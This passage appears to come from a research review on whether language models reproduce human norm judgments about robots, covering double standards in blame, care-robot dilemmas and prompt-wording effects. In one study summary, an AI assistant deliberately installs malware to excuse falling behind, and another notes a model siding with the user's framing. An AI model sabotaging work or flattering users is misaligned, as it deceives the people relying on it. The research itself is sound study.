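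### How a robot's behavior looks to an observer

A robot may also need to predict how its behavior will come across. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested language models on this with 20 situations. In one, a mobile robot called Fetch tucks in its arms and crouches before it drives off, which may seem pointless to someone who doesn't know how it works. The models had to judge whether a human observer would find the behavior understandable or predictable, or whether it would reveal or hide the robot's goal. One hundred people answered the questions for comparison, 20 for each of five kinds of task.

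GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored highly at first, but their answers broke down when the scenarios also included details that should not affect the answer, or information that contradicted what the observer could know. In one case, the robot wears a label about its own behavior in print too small for the observer to read. A model that treats the label as something the observer knows is no longer predicting the observer's view. The same mistake could affect norm judgments, for example if a model predicted library visitors' judgments as though the visitors knew the robot was only following staff instructions.

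*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) found a similar limit with questionnaires that people filled in after interacting with a robot. Across different models, the models' ratings of how engaged people were agreed with the human ratings, but their ratings of how strange the interaction felt did not. This is a concern for designers because a robot can make people uneasy without breaking any stated rule.

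### Whom a robot should help first

Only one of the larger comparisons covers care settings, and its human data are not about robots. Ng and Kasneci (2026) wrote nine dilemmas in care, education and public services for *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. In one dilemma, a therapy robot must choose between helping three residents with dementia and helping one, and all of them risk severe distress. Others require a choice between a younger and an older person, or between a CEO and a homeless patient. Four models made 57,600 choices in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, with each language representing one country.

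Ng and Kasneci compared the models' choices with those from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people in many countries chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They checked, for example, whether the models favored the larger group more often in countries where people more strongly preferred saving more lives. They used Kendall's τ, which compares countries two at a time. It is 1 if the model orders every pair as people did, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if correct and reversed pairs balance or every pair is tied. Across all the models and dilemmas, τ was 0.086, so the models hardly followed the differences between countries. The best model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315.

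A model can get a low τ even when it chooses to help the same people that humans would. On balance, people in all four countries preferred to save the larger group, and differed only in how strongly. A model that always helps the larger group therefore picks each country's preferred option but still gets a τ of 0. GPT-4o came close to this, giving identical answers for all four countries in 83% of the cells that offered a choice between helping many people and helping few.

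The benchmark may also not suit care robots, which is a bigger problem. People who want a car to spare as many lives as possible may still want a care robot to go first to whoever is most distressed, regardless of how many people need help. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge the risk of moving a benchmark from one context to another, and assume only that the order of the countries carries over. No one has tested that assumption by asking people in these countries about care robots.

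### Settings without data

The home is the best-covered setting, through the living-room scenes and *InterSocialBench*. Workplace coverage consists of Wen and colleagues' eight scenarios, with 12 or 13 people each, and a few items from de Graaf and Malle. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) also scores vision-language models against people's ratings of actions such as delaying an office cleaning by an hour, but it is about privacy.

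Hospitals appear in only two or three items, such as the robot nurse with the present or another that brings an older man tea when he asks for a second cup of coffee. That is too few to show whether a model knows what patients, visitors and nurses expect on a ward. The only comparison for care homes uses the car-crash data. No study appears to have compared a model's ratings with people's for a robot in a library, so someone designing a library robot would have to extrapolate from ratings of robots in living rooms, where talking aloud is normal.

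## The same act by a human and by a robot

Language models can learn from far more text about librarians than about library robots. This gap would matter little if people applied the same norms to both, because a designer could ask a model what a librarian should do and build the robot to do it. To test whether people do, researchers describe an act by a human to one group and the same act by a robot to another. There is a double standard if the two groups judge the act differently.

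De Graaf and Malle used this design for the everyday behaviors that Wachowiak and colleagues later asked language models about. De Graaf and Malle's 2018 paper covers the behaviors that the two groups rated differently. The groups rated other behaviors alike, so a designer can't correct for the double standard by lowering every rating by a fixed amount and has to know which behaviors it affects.

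### A runaway train

Much of the research on double standards uses a dilemma set in a mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies in which people blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for switching the train, but blamed the human more for switching it than for doing nothing.

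The robot's appearance also affects blame. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarizes earlier work in which people blamed a robot more for inaction than for action only when it looked like a machine. They blamed a humanoid robot and an AI without a body more for action, as they did a human.

In their own experiment, Starr and colleagues asked 555 people to judge a human or robot assistant who only advises the repairman. On a scale from 0 to 10, average blame for recommending the switch was 3.3 for the human and 4.2 for the robot. For recommending against it, the averages were 3.4 and 5.3. The gap between human and robot was 0.56 standard deviations for recommending against the switch, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.88. For recommending the switch it was 0.26, with an interval that included zero.

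Of the 370 people who read about the robot, 38.9% rejected it as a meaningful target of blame, and these figures exclude them. Comparing a model's blame ratings with these averages therefore means comparing them only with the ratings of people who were willing to blame a robot.

Blame is also different from a norm. People may agree that a human and a robot should both switch the train, yet be more forgiving of a human who can't bring himself to do it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, cite thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues in which people held humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas, but blamed humans less for inaction. Their own experiment with 1,002 adults in the United States also found no clear difference between the repairman and the robot:

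| Whom people judged | Switching is permissible | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to switch | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The norms may differ even though the figure is 71.1% in both conditions. Each condition had about 250 participants, so the true difference could be as large as about 8 percentage points in either direction. On the question of what the actor should do, the gap is 5.6 points, with an interval from about −2 to 13.

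Mentioning the engineers had a clearer effect than replacing the human with a robot. It lowered by 10.4 percentage points the share of participants who thought the robot should switch the train. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object either to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule or to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written explanations give some support to the second possibility. Among those who read about the programmed robot, 12.4% mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% when the description left out the engineers.

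In other dilemmas, people do judge humans and machines differently. Chen and Xie cite research in which people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of total welfare when distributing scarce resources. They also cite a finding that more people approve of sacrificing someone as a means of saving others when a robot does it than when a human does. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on rescue decisions. People judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. The paper describes this as a heightened moral standard for robots, so people don't simply expect robots to save as many lives as possible.

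### Roles and reputations

A library robot will take over parts of a human role, and people may not apply the norms of that role to a machine. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 adults in the United States about seven relationships, such as teacher and student or customer and seller. Both parties were human in one condition, and in the other a superintelligent AI ten years in the future replaced one of them. Participants rated how far each party should care for the other, hold authority, trade favors, or behave romantically.

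People resisted norms of care and romance between a human and an AI, and they wanted humans to keep at least equal authority in nearly every relationship, even when the human was a student and the AI was the teacher. The researchers compared the distributions of answers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The difference was small for romantic behavior between teacher and student (0.08), which people rejected whether or not the teacher was human, and for trading favors between romantic partners (0.15). The study is about an imagined AI without a specified body, but the finding on authority is relevant to a library robot that tells visitors to be quiet.

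People may also hold one machine's misconduct against all machines. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), participants read about a human or AI assistant at a company. The assistant either deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or installs ordinary software. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and the group it belongs to, would be to act immorally.

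| Group that people rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct by one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, both groups' reputations suffered, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second, the misconduct damaged the reputation of AIs but hardly that of humans. This effect was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as much alike.

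The double standard here is in how much the ratings changed. Even after the misconduct, people expected less immoral behavior from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). They also didn't judge the individual AI more harshly than the individual human. The paper describes the chatbot in the first study as the more harshly judged assistant, but the averages it reports after the misconduct are 4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human. People also expected worse behavior from the human offender in the second study.

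### Comparing two differences

To find out whether a model reproduces a double standard, a researcher has it rate each act twice, once with a human actor and once with a robot. For act i, let h<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup> and h<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup> be people's average ratings for the robot and the human, and let m<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup> and m<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup> be the model's. The test correlates the two differences across acts:

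d<sub>i</sub> = h<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup> − h<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup>  and  e<sub>i</sub> = m<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup> − m<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup>

Wachowiak and colleagues did this with the behaviors that people had judged differently. The models saw one description at a time, so they never compared the two actors directly. The rank correlations with people's differences were low:

| Rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters |
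|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| Desirability | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Surprisingness | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.11 |

Only GPT-4's 0.64 was statistically significant. Wachowiak and colleagues explain that the models tended to give an act the same score whether a human or a robot performed it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its average on this test by 0.24.

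This is compatible with GPT-4's correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 for human and robot actors separately. Those correlations come from other behaviors, the ones people judged alike, but a model could produce both results even on the same acts. The invented ratings below use the 0–9 appropriateness scale.

| Act | People: librarian | People: robot | Difference | Model: librarian | Model: robot | Difference |
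|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide a visitor to a shelf on request | 8 | 7 | −1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tell a loud visitor to be quiet | 7 | 5 | −2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Greet every visitor aloud | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Clear away a book left open | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.98 for the librarian and 0.97 for the robot, but the differences between the two actors' ratings correlate at exactly 0. Most of the variation in ratings is between acts, since guiding a visitor is far more welcome than clearing away a book, whoever does it. The model gets this right, which is enough for a high correlation in each column. Subtracting one rating from the other removes what the two actors have in common and leaves the difference between them, which the model gets wrong. A designer would see the error in the second row, where the model rates a reprimand as equally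 acceptable from the robot and the librarian.

The correlation can also miss a double standard. If people rated every act exactly one point lower for a robot than for a human, their differences would all be −1 and the correlation would be undefined. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference in people's ratings and in the model's.

### How much could be noise

Differences between ratings are noisier than the ratings themselves. Let q<sub>R</sub> and q<sub>H</sub> be the reliabilities of people's averages for the robot and for the human, and r<sub>RH</sub> the correlation between those averages. If both sets of averages have the same spread and their random errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

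q<sub>D</sub> = [(q<sub>R</sub> + q<sub>H</sub>)/2 − r<sub>RH</sub>] / (1 − r<sub>RH</sub>)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If each average has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is random error, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Random error accounts for 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of that, or half. The reliability falls further as people's judgments of humans and robots become more alike, and at a correlation of 0.85 it is only 0.33.

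If de Graaf and Malle's differences have a reliability of 0.5, a trial value that may be too high or too low, the noise ceiling for the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing GPT-4's correlations by 0.71 gives about 0.91 for intentionality, 0.28 for desirability and 0.04 for surprisingness. On that assumption, GPT-4 reproduced the differences in intentionality about as well as the data allow but mostly missed the others. Noise alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to the 0.20 found for desirability only if the reliability were (0.20/0.8)², or about 0.06, which would make the human differences almost pure noise.

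The small number of behaviors adds further uncertainty. If there were 20, the 95% interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.59 for desirability and from about −0.42 to 0.46 for surprisingness. At a reliability of 0.5, a model with a true correlation of 0.8 would score about 0.57 on average, which is barely inside the first interval and outside the second. Noise and a small sample could together hide a moderate ability to predict the double standard, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one. The researchers also observed that the models often gave both actors the same score, and this observation doesn't depend on the quality of the human data.

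Rounding may partly explain those identical scores. The models had to answer in whole numbers, and the researchers took only the most likely answer, while the human averages could differ by a fraction of a point. A model that leaned slightly toward a lower score for the robot would still have answered 3 both times. Asking for decimals, as Strimling and colleagues did in their survey comparison, would reveal these differences.

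A new test would need many raters. Suppose the true differences vary across acts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual ratings vary by 2 points. With k raters for each actor, the reliability of the difference is 0.5² / (0.5² + 2 × 2²/k). Forty raters per actor are enough to estimate a single average well, but they give a reliability of only 0.56 for the difference. Reaching 0.8 takes 128 per actor. Having the same people rate both actors would reduce the noise, because each person's general strictness cancels out, but they may guess the study's purpose and try to be consistent.

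The researchers also have to specify the kind of robot. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated the moral agency of various AI systems from 0 to 100, giving a Roomba vacuum cleaner 23 on average and a self-driving Tesla 55. If participants imagine something like a Roomba and the model answers about something like a Tesla, the differences they report between a human and a robot may not match, even if the model understands people's norms for each kind of robot.

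### What newer models do

The difference test has not been rerun on current models, so it is unknown whether they hold robots to stricter or looser standards than they hold humans. Two later studies of related questions suggest what to look for.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reproduced earlier findings of close agreement between models and people on 30 moral scenarios, then changed a few words in the scenarios. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same. Replacing "human" with "robot" is the same kind of change, and GPT-4 failed in the same way. The models tested in the 2025 paper included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1, which, like GPT-4, are far from current.

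The other study raises the possibility that a model can predict a double standard without applying it. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models consistently favored fairness when asked what is right, but predicted that people would often act out of loyalty. When asked to decide for themselves, the models followed their own judgments of what is right. Wachowiak and colleagues asked for the model's own rating, so a model might give a human and a robot the same score by its own standards and still correctly predict that library visitors would score them differently. A simple test would be to ask the same model for its own two ratings and for its predictions of people's two averages, then score both differences.

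### Whether to build the double standard in

Even if a model reproduced people's double standard, a designer would still have to decide whether to follow it. Chen and Xie distinguish three sets of norms that a machine could follow: those for a human in the same situation, those for a machine, and those for the people who program it. Their experiment suggests that the norms for programmers can be stricter than the other two sets.

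The simplest argument for following the norms for machines is that people will judge the robot by them. If visitors accept a reprimand from a librarian but resent one from a robot, a robot that reprimands them will annoy them, even if they shouldn't mind. They may also have good reasons for treating the two differently. A librarian can notice that a loud visitor is in distress, and can answer to the visitor and the library for a mistake. Nine studies by Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found that people don't want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they see machines as lacking a complete mind. Anyone who shares that view of machines has little reason to dismiss the aversion as prejudice. If misconduct by one AI harms the reputation of all, designers also have a practical reason to be careful.

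However, the double standard changes with details that seem morally irrelevant. A robot that followed people's blame in the mine dilemma would have to behave differently depending on whether it looked human. Mentioning the engineers also changed people's answers, although every robot has engineers, so it isn't obvious which answer should count. Some of the difference may come from the label alone. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. A robot that withheld good directions because visitors prefer to get them from a person would be less useful without being any safer.

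When people judge a robot differently from a human, the designer's response should depend largely on whether their reasons would hold once they knew the robot better. Some visitors may dislike a robot's reprimands because it can't recognize distress. That is a real limitation, and the designer should respect the difference until the robot improves. Others may dislike the reprimands because the robot is unfamiliar, and they may change their minds after a month. A designer can investigate this by asking people for their reasons along with their ratings, then asking again once they have used the robot.

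The direction of the double standard also matters. When people are stricter with robots, complying is often easy, since the robot can fetch a librarian instead of speaking to the loud visitor itself. When they are more lenient, as with some sacrifices, their approval is a poor reason to let a robot do what they would forbid a person from doing. The case for caution is weaker when inaction is harmful. A robot that sees a visitor collapse should call for help at once, even if people would prefer that a human decide.

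## Changing the wording, the scale and the reasoning instructions

Most of the studies described so far asked a model each question in only one or two forms, but a designer could ask it in many. For example, "Should the robot tell a loud visitor to be quiet?" and "Would you object if the robot asked a loud visitor to lower their voice?" concern the same act. The designer could also ask for a number, a yes or no, or a paragraph of advice. If the model's judgment changes with the form of the question, a single answer is weak evidence about the norm.

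To test this, researchers keep the act and the setting fixed, change one feature of the prompt, and measure how far the judgment moves. Some of the movement is random, so they also need to repeat the identical prompt. Some of it may be justified, because new words can change the meaning, so they should make the same change in a questionnaire for people. If m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> are the model's average ratings under wordings A and B, and h<sub>A</sub> and h<sub>B</sub> are people's, then

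excess movement = (m<sub>B</sub> − m<sub>A</sub>) − (h<sub>B</sub> − h<sub>A</sub>)

Suppose people rate "reprimand a loud visitor" one point lower than "ask a loud visitor to be quiet" because a reprimand is harsher. A model that also rates the reprimand one point lower has an excess movement of 0. A model that rates it four points lower has an excess movement of −3, because its rating drops too much with the change of word. A model that rates both the same has an excess movement of +1, because its ratings don't reflect a real difference.

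Few studies measure how people's judgments respond to the same changes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and leaves open whether models' judgments shift more. None of the studies below tests judgments about how robots should behave, so applying their results to robots is an inference.

### The word "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, compared models with people. They inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into sentences and asked whether the result expressed an obligation. One set of about 445 sentences describes people doing what their role requires, such as a dog walker who makes sure dogs get outside. Another describes everyday acts that nobody has to do, such as playing with a boy's toy cars. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several small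 open models, all now well behind the best current models.

The paper reports how often six of these models labeled sentences as obligations. They did so for 0% to 4% of everyday sentences without a keyword and 54% to 98% of those with one. "Must" had the strongest effect on these sentences and "have to" the weakest.

One hundred university-educated people judged five sentences each, with and without "must". They rated how clearly the sentence implied an obligation:

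| | People, without "must" | People, with "must" | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of a role | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday acts | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

"Must" affects people's judgments too, and Park and colleagues don't count that as an error. They use the term "bias" only when a model finds an obligation in a sentence that has none, just because it contains the word. For everyday acts, "must" raised people's average rating by 1.43 points and GPT-4o's by 4.80. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, but GPT-4o's average of 0.10 is possible only on the 0-to-5 scale. Even if people used the 1-to-5 scale, the difference is large, since "must" moved their average by 36% of the scale and GPT-4o's by 96%.

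GPT-4o also made the opposite error. When the wording left out "must", it rated the duties of a role as barely obligatory, while people's average rating was above the middle of the scale. A designer who asks whether "the robot must greet every visitor" is an obligation may therefore get a yes because of the word "must", and one who leaves the word out may miss a real duty.

The wording of the question explains part of the result. The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term that could mean only that the sentence contains a word like "must". Asking about an "obligation" instead gave similar results. But when the prompt asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered no for nearly all everyday sentences, with or without a keyword like "must". The keyword also made little difference in 110 scenarios where something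 interfered with an obligation, such as a family emergency that prevents a volunteer from keeping a promise to a food bank.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues tested putting four labeled examples in the prompt, two obligations and two non-obligations, and asking the model to explain its reasoning. They chose the examples so that the keyword did not indicate the label. Averaged over six models, the share of everyday sentences labeled as obligations fell from 88% to 41% with the examples alone, and to 28% when the model also explained its reasoning. The share of real duties labeled as obligations stayed at about 95%. The seventh model, Exaone-8B, recognized only 44% of the real duties when given both the examples and the reasoning instruction.

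Partial versions of the remedy were unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned without examples, it still labeled at least 94% of everyday sentences as obligations. Given a single example of an obligation, Llama 3.1 8B went from labeling every duty as an obligation to labeling 3% of them that way. Replacing "must" with weaker words such as "recommend" also failed, because GPT-4o then labeled none of the real duties as obligations.

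### How models write about obligation

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, counted expressions such as "must", "should" and "have to" in replies that people and models wrote to requests for advice and moral judgment. People used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, while the eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times.

The gap is mostly in "have to" and "should". Averaged over collections of news-style narratives and of questions and answers, people wrote "have to" 5.3 times per 10,000 words and models 1.7 times. Models used "must" (3.4 against 2.5) and "need to" slightly more than people did, and preferred "cannot" to "can't". Hart and colleagues suggest that models have picked up the habits of formal writing, though they accept that later training may also play a part. The pattern depends on the genre. In student essays,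 people wrote "need to" 7.7 times per 10,000 words and GPT-4o only 0.3 times.

These counts measure style rather than judgment, because nobody asked the models whether any act was required. Some of the counted words don't even express obligation, as in "she must be tired". A model that rarely writes "should" could still agree with people about which acts are required. The finding matters for lists of norms, where a researcher might infer how strong an obligation is from the verb. If a model writes "the robot needs to speak quietly" and visitors write "it should speak quietly", the difference may only be one of register. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking separately for a numerical rating of each norm's strength.

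### Required, allowed or forbidden

An obligatory act is also permitted, so a model that answers yes to "Must the robot speak quietly?" should also answer yes to "May the robot speak quietly?" *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on such inferences, with 640 problems about obligations and permissions. GPT-4o got 84% right without examples in the prompt. Most of the models often failed to infer a permission from an obligation, but accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

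Some of these failures may be reasonable readings of English. In one problem, the premise was that people must look after their health. GPT-4o refused to conclude that they "can choose to" do so, because that phrase implies that it is optional. Many people would probably refuse too. "May" has the same ambiguity, since someone who says that visitors may use a laptop usually implies that they need not.

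A designer can reduce the ambiguity by asking all three questions about each act and checking whether the answers fit together:

| "Must the robot do it?" | "May it?" | "Must it not?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Prescription |
| No | Yes | No | Permission |
| No | No | Yes | Prohibition |
| Yes | No | No | Probably a prescription, with "may" read as "optional" |
| No | No | No | Perhaps no norm covers the act |

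The other three combinations are contradictory because they include a yes to "Must it not?" and a yes to at least one of the other questions. An act that gets such answers needs human judgment.

### Yes or no, first or last

If a model approves of an act, it should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Let p<sub>+</sub> be the probability that a model endorses an act when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p<sub>−</sub> the probability when "no" is. Then

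stance = p<sub>+</sub> + p<sub>−</sub> − 1

pull toward "yes" = p<sub>+</sub> − p<sub>−</sub>

Suppose a model answers yes in 70% of runs when asked whether it approves of the robot's reprimand, and no in 40% of runs when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.1, which is close to neutral, and its pull toward "yes" is 0.3. A designer who asked only the first question would report 70% approval.

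Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, so it answered no to both questions in most cases. Huang also reversed the printed order of the options, and traced −0.70 of this pull to the word "no" and −0.21 to the option printed last.

Reversing the question and the order doesn't reveal every bias. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced yes and no with the neutral labels A and B, it showed a pull of 0.42 toward whichever answer agreed with the question. A bias toward the word "no" may have offset this tendency in the yes-or-no format. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such effect.

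These effects are largest for acts on which a model is undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p<sub>±</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ ± m)/s</sup>)

Here θ is the model's stance, measured with graded ratings from −1 to 1, m is how far the wording shifts it, and s is small for a model that gives decisive answers. With m and s both at 0.2, a model that is neutral about an act (θ = 0) endorses it in 73% of runs under one wording and 27% under the other. At a stance of 0.8, it endorses the act in 99% and 95% of runs. Rewording the question would have little effect if a library designer asked whether visitors may shout, but a large effect if the designer asked about greetings.

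A model can become more consistent without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios. After the researchers trained it to argue moral questions, this fell to 6.6%. But in another test, the trained model sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, against 45.3% before training), even when it was given both sides' versions. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

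### Paraphrases and points of view

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite the posts, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
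| Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| A new point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate field for general directions | 22.5% |

Minor edits changed verdicts no more often than chance. The other changes had a clear effect, even though two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found the underlying conflict unchanged in all of them. The study has no human comparison, and people might also judge a story differently when the person involved is not the one telling it. For the library robot, "The robot took away my book" could bring out a different norm from "The robot tidied a visitor's desk".

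Some findings change little when the prompt is reworded. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested ten versions of a sentence in which a user says whom they would prefer to save in a medical emergency. The strength of the sentence's influence on models depended on whether the user favored the young or the old, and the direction of this difference was mostly the same across versions. For GPT-5.2, it was the same in all ten.

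### Numbers, categories and free text

Huang's graded ratings were much steadier than yes-or-no answers. Models rated each course of action on 0–10 or 0–100 scales, with varied wording and with the scale running in either direction. The typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21 on a stance scale from −1 to 1, whereas some yes-or-no effects reached 0.9. Results in the 90-society survey comparison also changed little when models used a 0–100 scale or were asked directly about appropriateness instead of being asked to predict survey ratings.

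Studies of free-text answers gave conflicting results. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Of these replies, 97.5% contained a clear decision. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and the results correlated at about 0.87 with the graded ratings. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the answer categories, 55% of verdicts changed.

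The difference probably comes from what the prompts asked for. Huang's models had to choose between two courses of action. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models the story without instructions, and the replies were mostly support and practical advice. About a fifth contained no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of the change may also come from the classification, since two people who sorted a sample of the replies into the five categories agreed on only 66% of them. A designer who wants a judgment in free text should therefore ask for a decision explicitly.

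### Reasoning before the answer

For the robot vignettes, step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4's agreement with people. Newer studies have examined whether reasoning makes judgments more stable, not whether it brings them closer to people's. In Huang's experiment, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero, from −0.91, and Claude Opus 5's also shrank. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of the options' order and left the effect of the answer word in place. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls, so researchers should report how much reasoning a model actually did.

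Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models trained to reason, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts still changed with the form of the prompt. Verdicts were less stable in dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the instability, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable. On the logic problems of Ozeki and colleagues, one worked example per problem type raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 97%, while step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 85%.

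It is still unknown whether reasoning brings the norm judgments of 2026 models closer to people's, and the stability tests can't resolve this.

### A paraphrase test

A researcher can check whether a model's judgments depend on wording with the following procedure.

1. Write at least ten paraphrases of each item. Keep the act, the actor, the setting and the kind of norm the same, and vary the sentence structure and the synonyms. Changing "may" to "must" is not a paraphrase.
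2. Have two judges compare each paraphrase with the original. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tested paraphrases of 262 prompts, two models separately judged whether the meaning and the task were the same, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. For norms, people from the community are better judges, since they know how others there would read a phrase.
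3. Put every paraphrase to the model several times, each in a new conversation, and alternate the order of any answer options.
4. Have separate groups of people rate the original and a few of the paraphrases. With 40 raters per wording and a spread of 2 points between raters, only a difference of more than about 0.9 points is clearly larger than sampling error.
5. Calculate the share of variance due to wording, then look at each item separately.

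For the last step, let V<sub>run</sub> be the variance between repeated answers to one paraphrase, R the number of repetitions, and V<sub>act</sub> the variance between acts. Then

V<sub>word</sub> = (variance of the paraphrases' average ratings for one act) − V<sub>run</sub>/R

share due to wording = V<sub>word</sub> / (V<sub>act</sub> + V<sub>word</sub> + V<sub>run</sub>)

The subtraction removes the part of the difference between paraphrases that is noise. With several acts, V<sub>word</sub> is averaged over them. Huang uses a similar calculation and finds that differences between dilemmas account for 79% to 97% of the variance in graded ratings, depending on the model and its settings.

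Suppose a model rates the robot's reprimand on the 0–9 scale, and its average ratings for five of the paraphrases are 6.0, 5.6, 5.2, 4.3 and 3.9. The variance of these averages is 0.775. If V<sub>run</sub> is 0.5 and there are ten repetitions, V<sub>word</sub> is 0.775 − 0.05, or 0.725. If the variance between acts is 4.3 and the other acts are about as sensitive to wording, the share of the total variance due to wording is 0.725/5.525, or 13%. This share is small because the acts differ so much from each other, so it doesn't show whether the verdict on any one act is stable. Here, the reprimand's average rating is above the midpoint of 4.5 for three of the paraphrases and below it for the other two.

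Researchers should also not report that a model has learned a norm if its verdict on that norm flips under paraphrase. A verdict flips when the average rating crosses the threshold or the most common label changes, and the change is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. A few paraphrases can agree by luck. If a fifth of all reasonable wordings would flip a verdict, five paraphrases would miss the problem 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>) and ten would miss it 11% of the time. A model that passes this test can still be consistently wrong, so researchers still have to compare its answers with people's.

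People's ratings also help explain a flip. If the model's verdict flips but people's ratings stay the same, the designer should ask visitors about that act instead of relying on the model. If people's ratings flip too, the item, like "reading in church", probably describes two acts, so the researcher should split it and test each act separately.

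## Contested cases: one answer where people are divided

Suppose a hospital robot finds out that a patient has skipped her medication and tells her family. On the 0–9 scale, twenty people rate this act 1 because they see it as a breach of her privacy, and twenty rate it 9 because her family could help her. The average is 5, although nobody gave it that rating.

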